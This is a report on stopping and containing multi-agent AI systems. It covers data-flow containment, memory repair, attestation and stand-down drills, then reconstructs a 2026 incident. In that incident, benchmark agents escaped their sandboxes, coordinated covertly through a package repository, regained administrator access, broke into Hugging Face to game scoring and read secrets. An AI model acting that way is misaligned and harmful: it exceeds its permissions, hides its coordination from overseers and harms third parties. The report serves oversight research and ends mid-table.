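Suppose A misreads a supplier's email and records in a shared file that an order has arrived, when it hasn't. B2 reads the file, matches the supplier's invoice to the order and tells C that the invoice is ready to pay. C adds it to the payment list for C1. Someone then notices the mistake and stops A. Because A has no sub-agents, even a cascade stop would stop only A, and the company still pays for goods it never received.

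Stopping R would prevent that payment, but it would also end all the correct work in the run. The subtree is the wrong boundary for a stop here because the mistake spread through data that agents read, not through delegation. Reid and colleagues treat such "propagation and contagion" as a separate category of multi-agent failure. Permission limits don't prevent it, and every agent here stayed within its permissions. Muruaga's ceilings limit what a compromised sub-agent can do itself, but A can cause a payment through C1 without having permission to pay itself.

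### A record of who read what

Airlock, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, traces which agents a mistake has reached and blocks the harmful actions that could result. It relies on a runtime called EdgeCitadel. Each machine runs a background program, the site daemon, and agents must go through it to start sub-agents, exchange data or act on the outside world. The daemon records these events in a journal, which it sends to a central coordinator.

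The coordinator combines the journals into a graph with three kinds of arrows. Data arrows run from an agent's output to whoever reads it, session arrows link successive turns that share a memory, and authority arrows run from parent to child. Contamination spreads along data and session arrows according to this rule:

taint(*v*) ⇔ *v* ∈ *X*<sub>0</sub>, or there is an arrow *u* → *v* with taint(*u*) and *t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) ≤ *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u* → *v*)

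*X*<sub>0</sub> is the source that the alert names. Any other item *v* becomes contaminated only if it used something from another item *u* at or after the moment *u* became contaminated. If A made the false entry at 10:05, then B1, which read the file at 10:03, is clean, but B2, which read it at 10:07, is contaminated.

Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the daemon treats everything the agent received as used. This can mark too many entries as contaminated. In a trial with three coding assistants, Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as contaminated because of three writes based on outdated text.

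### Quarantine or a smaller cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine, which pauses each contaminated agent, blocks its effects and holds its outputs. In the invoice run, this would pause C, so the correct payments C was preparing would also be delayed.

The alternative, called the optimized cut, looks for the cheapest set of switches that keeps contaminated work away from protected effects, which are the effects the operator most wants to prevent. A switch can reversibly hold a task, an agent's outgoing effects or a single queued event. It can also permanently revoke a permission, a credential or access to a particular target. The coordinator draws the live work as a graph *G*, in which each arrow is a possible next event, and estimates the healthy work *c*(*a*) that each switch *a* would cost. It then chooses a set of switches *K*:

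minimise Σ<sub>*a* ∈ *K*</sub> *c*(*a*), such that no path runs from *s* to *t* in *G* after removing every arrow in ∪<sub>*a* ∈ *K*</sub> *R̂*(*a*)

Here *s* stands for the contaminated work and *t* for the protected effects. *R̂*(*a*) contains only the arrows that a switch can remove in time:

*R̂*(*a*) = { *e* ∈ *R*(*a*) : *t*<sub>now</sub> + β + *L*(*a*) < *d*(*e*) }

*R*(*a*) is everything the switch can remove, *d*(*e*) is the earliest moment at which event *e* could happen, *L*(*a*) is the expected delay in applying the switch, and β is a small allowance for planning. Zhan and colleagues normally set *L* to 400 milliseconds and β to 50 milliseconds, so a switch is treated as able to prevent an event only if the earliest the event could happen is more than 450 milliseconds away. In words, the coordinator has to close every route from the bad data to a protected effect in time, while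 losing as little healthy work as possible.

A small version can be solved by hand. Suppose B2 has read the false record but hasn't yet sent its matches to C, and the company protects its accounts and its bank payments. B2 can write to the accounts directly, and its matches can reach the bank through C and C1. The figures below are invented and represent minutes of healthy work lost.

| Switch | Closes the route to the accounts | Closes the route to the bank | Cost |
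|---|---|---|---|
| Block B2's writes to the accounts | Yes | No | 1 |
| Hold B2's message to C | No | Yes | 2 |
| Pause B2 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Revoke C1's permission to pay | No | Yes | 8 |

With plenty of time, the first two switches close both routes for a total of 3, which is less than the total for pausing B2. Suppose instead that B2's message will reach C in 0.3 seconds. Neither holding the message nor pausing B2 can close the bank route in time, but if C1's next payment is 20 seconds away, there is still time to revoke its permission. The cut with the lowest total is then to block the writes and revoke the permission, for a total of 9. A calculation that ignored deadlines would still choose the cut that totals 3, and the message would get through.

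The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But Airlock's switches are usually nested. For example, pausing B2 also blocks its writes. For nested switches, a standard maximum-flow calculation finds the exact answer, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

### Hold first, release later

Agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, and journals from different machines arrive in no fixed order. Airlock therefore uses a protocol called fence-then-prune:

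1. **Fence.** It applies the first cut and labels everything the contamination could still reach, so that new actions from there start on hold. If time is short, it also holds everything that leaves the contaminated area.
2. **Wait.** Each machine confirms its switches and gives the journal position at which they took effect. The coordinator reads every journal up to that position, updates the contamination and checks that every protected effect is out of reach.
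3. **Prune.** It calculates the cheapest cut again, puts any new switches in place and releases the holds it no longer needs. Permanent revocations remain.

Zhan and colleagues prove that once the check in step 2 succeeds, contaminated work can't cause a protected effect, even while Airlock releases holds. The proof doesn't cover the time between the alert and the successful check, which had a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests. If a machine doesn't respond, Airlock reports the outcome as indeterminate and keeps its holds in place. When the researchers left out part of the labels in a model of the protocol, contaminated effects got through in 31 of 400 runs.

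### The smart-home tests

The first test used a service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule once, at startup. An assistant answered a user request every two seconds, and 30% of the requests switched a desk lamp. An automation agent operated two other devices and never read the schedule. Zhan and colleagues put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant started.

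By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were contaminated and 7 bad lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 bad commands could still be prevented, and the first was due in 7.6 seconds. Cancelling queued commands would probably not have helped much. In the related workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable effects when the alert came, and the rest would come from work that hadn't started.

This table gives the averages after the late alert, over five runs of each policy:

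| Policy | Bad lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule had no effect because the assistant already had it in memory. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation. Full quarantine did no better than stopping the team. The optimized cut kept the assistant running, but all of its answers were contaminated. Zhan and colleagues allowed this by leaving replies unprotected, but a company whose customers rely on those answers might well prefer that the assistant give none.

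Airlock also did worse than the simpler policy of rejecting the schedule when the alert came early. Rejection kept all 45 answers correct, while both forms of Airlock averaged nine because their hold arrived before the assistant's first read in only one run out of five. In simulation, the cut blocked that read in all 120 runs once contaminated answers no longer counted as useful work. The result depends heavily on what the operator tells the system to protect and to count as useful work.

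The optimized cut did better in a second application, in which language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. Across 161 runs with six model setups, the agent that read a corrupted booking always acted on it. In 20 runs without containment, using Gemma 4 and three commercial models, the agents issued 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. They issued none with either form of Airlock. When the error entered through the root planner, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

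### How much healthy work survived

The full evaluation includes 1,832 testbed runs, the 161 smart-home runs and 24,266 simulation records. Most of the testbed comparisons used scripted workers instead of language models, so that every policy faced the same fault. Zhan and colleagues counted a run as clean if no contaminated protected effect occurred after the alert. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk survived without being redone.

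| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint eventually got most of the healthy tasks finished, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. In the invoice run, the repeated actions could include payments.

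Airlock kept 82 percentage points more healthy work than LangGraph's checkpoint method and 96 points more than cancelling the run, the two LangGraph controls that did not leak. Zhan and colleagues' summary gives the gain over leak-free alternatives as 68 to 96 points, but the 68 comes from a comparison with LangGraph's "block and resume", which leaked in 12 of 18 runs.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the record of who read what, and less from the minimum cut. A simpler version of Airlock, quarantine, held contaminated outputs and effects without pausing any agents. It was clean in all 54 runs of the main comparison and kept a median of 94% of the work, using 7 control messages per run compared with 26.5 for the cut. The cut did clearly better when contaminated agents were constantly starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions, keeping 100% of the work compared with 54% for quarantine.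 But in 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the cut kept slightly less work than quarantine.

### What Airlock depends on

Airlock assumes that an alert has already been raised. Its own detectors caught 35 of 36 runs in which an agent exceeded its permissions or limits, but agent A stayed within both when it wrote the false record, so another system or a person would have to detect that mistake.

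An alert may also identify only a symptom, such as a suspicious payment. Airlock can trace backwards to look for the cause, but in 36 test runs it ranked the symptom first and the true source second. When it applied containment only to the first candidate, it missed other branches that had received the same faulty plan, and none of the nine runs with a faulty plan was clean.

The record also requires complete mediation, as Khan's gate does. If A sends B2 information through a channel outside the daemon's control, such as the package repository that OpenAI's agents used, the record shows no arrow from A to B2, and B2 appears unaffected. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents don't adapt their behaviour to evade the system. Airlock can contain an agent misled by a hostile email, but not one that attacks the site daemon.

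At the busiest site, the slowest 1% of control messages took at least 2.3 seconds to confirm, nearly six times the planning estimate. Airlock releases nothing until the confirmation arrives, but a bad effect could still go through while it waits. When the researchers added a four-second delay and raised the estimate to match, nothing leaked past the cut in any of the 12 runs, while a version that ignored deadlines leaked in one run.

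Scale is a bigger obstacle. In a test with 63 agents, the coordinator fell so far behind that it often received journal entries more than 30 seconds late. Only 1 of 22 runs was clean after the alert, though Airlock never reported the fault as contained. The prototype works for about ten agents across three machines, which is enough for the invoice run but not for a large fleet.

### Repairing what agents remember

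Containment leaves the false record in B2's memory, so B2 could act on it again once it resumes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it classified reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure both in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their method starts from a memory that someone has identified as faulty and finds everything that depends on it. It keeps any conclusion that also has independent support, then reruns only the affected steps needed for a new answer. If B2 had also read a warehouse record showing that the order had arrived, its match could stand. One unaffected source is enough for the method to keep a conclusion, even if that source supports only part of it.

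In 150 constructed cases, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent used its memory again, the error returned in 26.6% of the cases the method had repaired, compared with 12.1% when the language model had judged what to repair. Rerunning nearly every step reduced the rate of returning errors to 7.1%, but took about 24 model calls instead of 6. An operator who expects to reuse the memory may find the extra calls worthwhile.

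*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts more cautiously, by withdrawing everything derived from the bad record. It then rebuilds items and returns only those that pass validation. Like Airlock, it uses a minimum cut, but it does so to choose which repairs are worth making. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. MEMOREPAIR left none, because it withdraws every affected item as long as the record of dependencies is complete. However, it restored only 5% to 45% of the items it classed as repairable, depending on the test.

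### Undoing effects across agents

Neither form of memory repair can recall a payment. The company needs to take a compensating action, such as asking for a refund. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that others can see and use an effect until the compensating action takes place. The restored state may also differ from the original.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes two ways in which this can leave other work wrong. In "contaminated speculation", one agent's lasting action depends on another agent's cancelled action. If C1's payment leads B2 to mark the invoice as settled and the company then recalls the payment, the accounts are wrong until someone corrects them too. In "phantom compensation", an outsider has already reacted. The supplier might have used the money to order more stock, which no command inside the company can reverse.

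Of the six agent runtimes that Trofimov and Novikov compared, one tries to prevent the first problem and none can control the second. The researchers also examined 98,291 tools available through MCP. Tools provide little help because MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat but include no instructions for undoing what it did.

Someone therefore has to work out the order of the repairs. Tallam notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents whose actions overlapped with it. *Mnemosyne* (2026) proposes undoing a whole group of linked steps in reverse order of dependency and logging each reversal without deleting the original entry. In the example, the company would reopen the invoice in the accounts, recall the payment, and then withdraw B2's match and A's record.

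A company can avoid some of this by delaying effects that are hard to undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group related tool calls into a transaction *T* and hold its emails and transfers until

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* reads or changes

Here *e*(*T*) is the transaction's place in the order of work, and the frontier shows how far earlier work on a resource has finished. So C1's payment would wait while A was still working on the delivery record. If A corrected the record meanwhile, Atomix would cancel the payment before it went out, because C1 had relied on an outdated version.

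In a test with emails, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. That result depends on developers having classified every tool correctly and listed everything it touches. Atomix also doesn't check whether a record is true. If A finished and left the false delivery record in place, the payment would go out unless the company separately checked the record against the warehouse's own.

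## How can an operator verify what is running and that it has stopped?

After ordering C's subtree to stop, the operator needs to confirm that C and C1 have ended. That depends on knowing which agents existed, what each one was (its model, prompt, tools and permissions) and what it had done. Each of these needs its own evidence. A complete list of agents doesn't show which model C1 was using, and neither the list nor proof of the model shows which payments C1 made.

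An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to get, but it is weak on all four points. A model generates "I have stopped" the same way it generates any other text, and in Munirathinam's tests many agents acknowledged a halt only after they had finished the task. A signed record from the harness is better, but Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature proves only that the software held the signing key. Software with a swapped model or a disabled safety filter could still produce a validly signed record.

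### Which agents exist

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as someone completes it. The Information Age opinion article *AI agents don’t need to break in* argues that quarterly access reviews are only snapshots, while agents act continuously and inherit permissions that nobody remembers granting.

Amazon's L3M runtime avoids part of this problem because its harness records each new agent and its parent in a ledger. According to Eisenach and colleagues, L3M also works out each agent's state from the ledger, a lock on the agent's session and the agent's saved records, rather than storing a label such as "running" or "done" that could go out of date. But the ledger doesn't include agents that someone starts outside L3M.

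An operator can look for such agents by comparing the register with the processes on each machine, the keys in use at the model gateway and the logins in use at the bank. As a quick test, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests picking a service account (a login for software) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

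### How attestation works

To identify an agent, an operator can start with workload identity, which gives each program its own credentials. SPIFFE, an open standard for this, uses signed identity documents that are usually short-lived. C1 could use one to identify itself to the payment gateway without sharing R's login. However, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE document even if its model is compromised or someone has tampered with the machine it runs on.

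Attestation adds evidence of the agent's state. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general architecture for it in 2023, called RATS. As Sokolov explains, an *attester* produces evidence about its own state, a *verifier* judges the evidence, and a *relying party* acts on the result. Suppose the payment gateway is the relying party and wants to check the machine that runs C1:

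1. As the machine starts, its software measures each component before loading it, by computing a hash (a short digital fingerprint). A security chip called a TPM adds each hash to a register.
2. The gateway sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the register with the value for the approved configuration. A statement from the chip's maker helps the verifier decide whether to trust the signing key.
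5. The gateway receives the result and accepts or refuses C1's payments.

The TPM updates its register as follows, where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ measurement)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so software that loads later can't erase an earlier measurement.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could save a good quote on Monday, swap the model on Tuesday and send Monday's quote again. But the nonce can't prevent a change made after the quote, so the gateway has to repeat the check at intervals or before each large payment.

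Sokolov tested four cases on a simulated TPM, using a placeholder value instead of a real measurement of the model. The verifier accepted a genuine quote. It rejected a quote with a changed model measurement, an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce, and a genuine quote with a forged record of the agent's work attached. It could detect the forgery because the quote included a hash of the real record. The test shows that the protocol can work, but not that it is secure on real hardware.

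### Attesting the agent as well as the machine

An agent's prompt and tools can change long after its machine has started, so several proposals measure more than the machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system whose signed report covers the platform, the agent's code, the model, the inputs and the result. To save time, Omega measures only the components added since its last measurement.

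*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check immediately before the agent's model runs. The software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the prompt with approved values, and doesn't run the model if anything differs. The implementation is a simulation that makes these comparisons in one process. It doesn't produce a signed report or measure the host. The check also doesn't cover agents that receive the request later, so checking C would not verify an agent at the bank.

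*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new tools unnoticed. It proposes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tool list. If C1 gained a tool, the hash would no longer match. A narrower proposal, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), gives the user signed evidence that a known safety filter handled a particular request and reply, without revealing the developer's agent.

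Most companies have a more basic problem because they rent their models and the provider controls the hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. Sokolov explains that the outputs may differ even if the model is the same, because model outputs are often partly random and parallel arithmetic can vary slightly even when the random choices are the same. The company can check C1's harness, prompt and tools itself, but it usually has to rely on the provider to confirm which model is running.

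### What a valid attestation leaves open

Suppose C1 passes every check, but a fraudster has put a false account number into the supplier register. C1 then pays the fraudster, and the attestation is still correct because C1 used the approved model, prompt and tools. Sokolov adds that attestation doesn't show whether anyone authorised an action, and that it requires trust in the chip's maker and the verifier.

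*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closer to checking behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the observed actions of an agent on a high-performance computing cluster satisfy constraints based on its authorised job. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. A similar constraint might require C1 to pay only accounts in the supplier register, but a payment to the fraudster's account would still satisfy it.

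The operator also needs a record of what each agent has done. *AI Identity* (2026) describes logs of actions, delegation and credential use that reveal later tampering. Such a log can't show that the software recorded everything. L3M records each action before starting it, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that, as with Temporal, a crash can happen after an action takes effect but before its result is recorded.

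### What L3M proves about permissions

L3M's ledger also holds each agent's grant, which is its set of permissions. Eisenach and colleagues used Lean's proof checker to prove that no agent can issue a grant to itself and that, as in Zhan and colleagues' runtime, when a parent starts a child, the child's grant stays within the parent's. They also proved that every descendant's grant stays within the root's, apart from access to its ancestors' own branches and mail, and they give a counterexample showing that this limit is false without the exception.

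These proofs allow R to give C1 a permission that C lacks, because when an agent later changes a grant, L3M checks the change against the agent that issues it, not against every agent in between. An operator therefore can't learn everything C1 may do by reading C's grant. The limit for the tree also stops applying once a person issues a new grant, since a person can grant anything.

L3M's proofs depend on software they don't cover, including the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and Git. The ledger is safe only from agents without the `wild` permission, which includes an unrestricted shell. An agent with `wild` could rewrite the ledger, and the only safeguard is a review of the command. `wild` is off in new grants, but an operator who relies on the ledger should check that no agent has ever held it.

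Each proof covers an individual check. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the checks work together. None of the main theorems proves that a stopped agent has no request still on its way to the outside world.

### What would prove a stop

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, imagines an operator who suspends a military logistics system. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through another service. The case is hypothetical, but Khan measured a similar failure, in which a run's actions took effect after the framework had reported it as cancelled. The article asks defence programmes to show that they can revoke authority across all delegated processes, and to confirm the result from independent records.

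For C's subtree, a "stopped" label should mean that all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Evidence from outside the agents | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No live process | The operating system shows that the control groups of C and C1 are empty. | Processes on other machines. |
| No valid credential | The bank and the gateways refuse a harmless test request with each old login. | A login that nobody knew the agents had. |
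| No pending effect | The gateways, message queues and bank show no unfinished request from the subtree. | Work that the bank's agent has passed on. |
| No scheduled restart | The scheduler, supervisors and recovery records contain nothing that could revive C or C1. | A job on a system that the operator doesn't control. |
| Silence for a stated period | The bank, mail server and gateways record no new activity from the subtree. | An agent that waits longer than the period. |

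The silence has to last longer than any action already under way could take to appear. Suppose the bank accepts C1's token until it expires, up to ten minutes after the stop, and a call to the bank can take 30 seconds. C1 could start a call just before the token expires, so the operator needs at least 10.5 minutes of silence.

Silence is weaker evidence for agents that rarely act. If a running agent acts at random moments, on average once every μ seconds, the chance that it does nothing for *T* seconds is

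*e*<sup>−*T*/μ</sup>

If an agent that pays an invoice every 20 seconds on average is still running, the chance that it makes no payments for ten minutes is practically zero. For an agent that acts once an hour on average, the chance of seeing no activity in ten minutes is 85%, and the operator would have to wait three hours to bring it down to 5%. No reasonable wait would reveal a job that C had scheduled for the next morning, so the operator needs to check the scheduler separately. A broken log would also show no activity, so the operator should send a marked test request by the same route and confirm that it appears in the log.

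### How many products document a stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents and found that 20 documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the operator's only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

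The researchers chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates by their autonomy, importance and public availability as of December 31, 2025. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public material, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They didn't test any of the agents, so the stop controls documented for 20 of the 30 may not work, and an agent with no documented stop control may still have one.

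Documentation can change quickly too. In an undated post, ServiceNow, whose agents are in the index, said its "AI Kill Switch" was still a month or two away, so it offered customers other ways to stop agents. The fastest was to cancel the workflow from a menu, which doesn't require an administrator.

### A stand-down drill for the invoice run

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends running the drills on agents that are working as a team, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. It also advises giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop.

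For the invoice run, the company could use a test bank and a copy of C's list of 40 payments. It should include the difficult cases: a slow bank call, a script that C1 has started outside the control plane, a job that C has scheduled for nine the next morning, and a request from C1 that B2 is still working on. The drill could then go as follows:

1. Compare the register with the processes, logins and gateway traffic, and explain every difference.
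2. When C1's thirteenth payment has passed the gateway but the bank hasn't yet accepted it, have the person on duty order a stop of C's subtree. Note the time.
3. At the test bank, count the payments that go through after the order. The thirteenth may still arrive, but a fourteenth means that the drill has failed.
4. Check for live processes, valid logins, pending effects and scheduled restarts. Find out whether B2 is still acting on C1's request.
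5. Restart the agent server and move the scheduler's clock to nine the next morning. Neither step should revive C or C1.
6. Watch for 10.5 minutes of silence.
7. Check that R, A, B and B1 can still work. Then start a new payment agent for the remaining 27 invoices and make sure that it pays none of them twice.

One successful drill is only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. After *n* drills without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below

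1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

That is 14% after 20 drills, and it takes 59 drills to get below 5%. The company would therefore need to automate the drill and repeat it after each major update. Some parts also need testing on the real systems. SANS, for instance, asks how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the company last did so "for real rather than on paper".

### When checks block healthy agents

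A strict check can stop good work as well as bad. Correcting a spelling mistake in C's prompt changes the prompt's hash, just as an attacker's rewrite would. Similarly, L3M ties a person's approval of a build script to the script's exact contents, so any edit blocks further runs until someone approves the new version. This is safe, but a harmless edit on a Friday evening could delay the work until Monday.

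Reviewing individual actions also takes time. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 computer tasks with a second model reviewing each shell command. The median review took 8.6 seconds. Reviewing increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and had no clear effect on how many tasks succeeded. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands. If nobody is present to decide, L3M rejects those commands by default, even if they are harmless.

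In the invoice run, the company could approve a new prompt's hash before installing the prompt, and accept both the old and new versions during the changeover. If a check still failed, the gateway could refuse C1's payments but let it keep reading invoices while someone investigated. If the verifier went down, payments would then be delayed, but the other agents could keep working.

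## What happened when AI laboratories had to halt their own agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop a fleet of agents that it was testing for cybersecurity skills. The agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had halted the same kind of test two weeks earlier, but the agents it started afterwards soon behaved like the previous ones.

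On August 26, OpenAI published its own technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did, mainly between July 7 and July 13. The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of model use for their analysis and could redact non-public information. They did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the times of its alerts and shutdowns come from OpenAI alone.

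### A fleet without a delegation tree

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the tasks in isolated environments called sandboxes and left some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from July 7, some with enough budget to work for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

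No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same package repository, and some found that they could leave one another messages there. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the benchmark was scored. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

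A cascade stop would have achieved little here, because OpenAI had started the agents separately and stopping one would have left the others running. The agents gave one another orders through messages, the kind of influence that Zhan and colleagues' data-flow containment is designed to trace. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. It had taken over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and less budget left, so work could continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The agents also had their own stop orders, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another.

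### The sequence of events

All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Began leaving messages in the repository and reached the internet. | An internal OpenAI team noticed both. |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the repository. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
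| July 4–6 | Overloaded the repository until it failed. | OpenAI discovered the intrusion, took the repository offline and replaced it with an empty copy. |
| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym runs. | OpenAI approved the restart. |
| July 8 | Reached the internet at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01. | |
| July 11 | Broke into Hugging Face. | |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. | The cause is unknown. |
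| July 13 | The remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face. | Hugging Face shut them out. |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. |
| July 19 | Regained administrator access and moved into other OpenAI systems. | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37. |
| July 20 | | OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs and linked its agents to the attack. |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives. |

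### Why the first halt did not last

The June alert came from a tool that detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the run continued on the advice of the on-call staff. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. OpenAI intervened only after their traffic had brought down the repository, and nobody had used a stop mechanism before then.

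The halt of July 5 and 6 was more thorough. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators, switched to a rebuilt repository that held none of the old messages, and paused some evaluations. The earliest new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on July 7. Agents reached the internet about three hours later, and a new message board appeared within another 16 hours.

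These measures had changed the repository but not the model. OpenAI says it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use a message board and reach the internet. Its later review found that training had sometimes reinforced this kind of improvised communication, and deleting the messages could not undo that training. The new agents also had the same unsolvable tasks and still shared a repository where they could leave traces for one another.

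The behaviour didn't depend on leftover messages, either, because agents came up with the idea of a board twice, separately, within about a day of the restart. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the main board at about 23:00 on July 8 didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one several hours earlier. Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

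Warnings also failed to reach the right people. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, and the June responders had found one too. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or the significance of the communication between agents. They seem to have treated the problem as a flaw in the repository software, which they fixed, rather than as a group of agents working together. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

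### What ended the attack on Hugging Face

The attack ended before OpenAI's incident responders knew about it. Activity dropped most after many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, exited simultaneously early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't discussed any budget about to run out. But the researchers didn't check how the transcripts ended, so the exit could have been a deliberate stop, a crash or a preset limit.

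On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access and contacted Modal, a cloud company, about a customer's sandbox that the agents had taken over. This stopped the agents from acting inside Hugging Face, but they kept running. Some treated the refusals as a temporary fault, and one decided to wait until the service recovered. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked.

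Hugging Face also couldn't ask the operator to stop the fleet, because it didn't know who the operator was. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still couldn't name a culprit, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

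The two companies connected their investigations on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Giving each agent a verifiable identity might have shortened the search, but only if the agents had presented it. These agents were using other people's logins.

### The second stop

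The agents behind the July 19 alert, some of which ran on a different internal model, had found material that earlier agents left in the repository and used it to become administrators again. Stopping every agent but leaving their files in place can therefore help later agents gain the same access.

Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. One agent completed its assigned challenge three minutes before the stop began.

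The agents had also created things that could outlast them. Early on July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. That day they also blocked new ExploitGym runs, which should be the first step in a full stop, and initially cut off all outbound network access for research workloads.

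Finding every copy of the model took longer. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work with the model's family had ended, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic, and shut it down. An inventory of running models would have helped as much as an inventory of agents.

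The following intervals come from the dates in OpenAI's report:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
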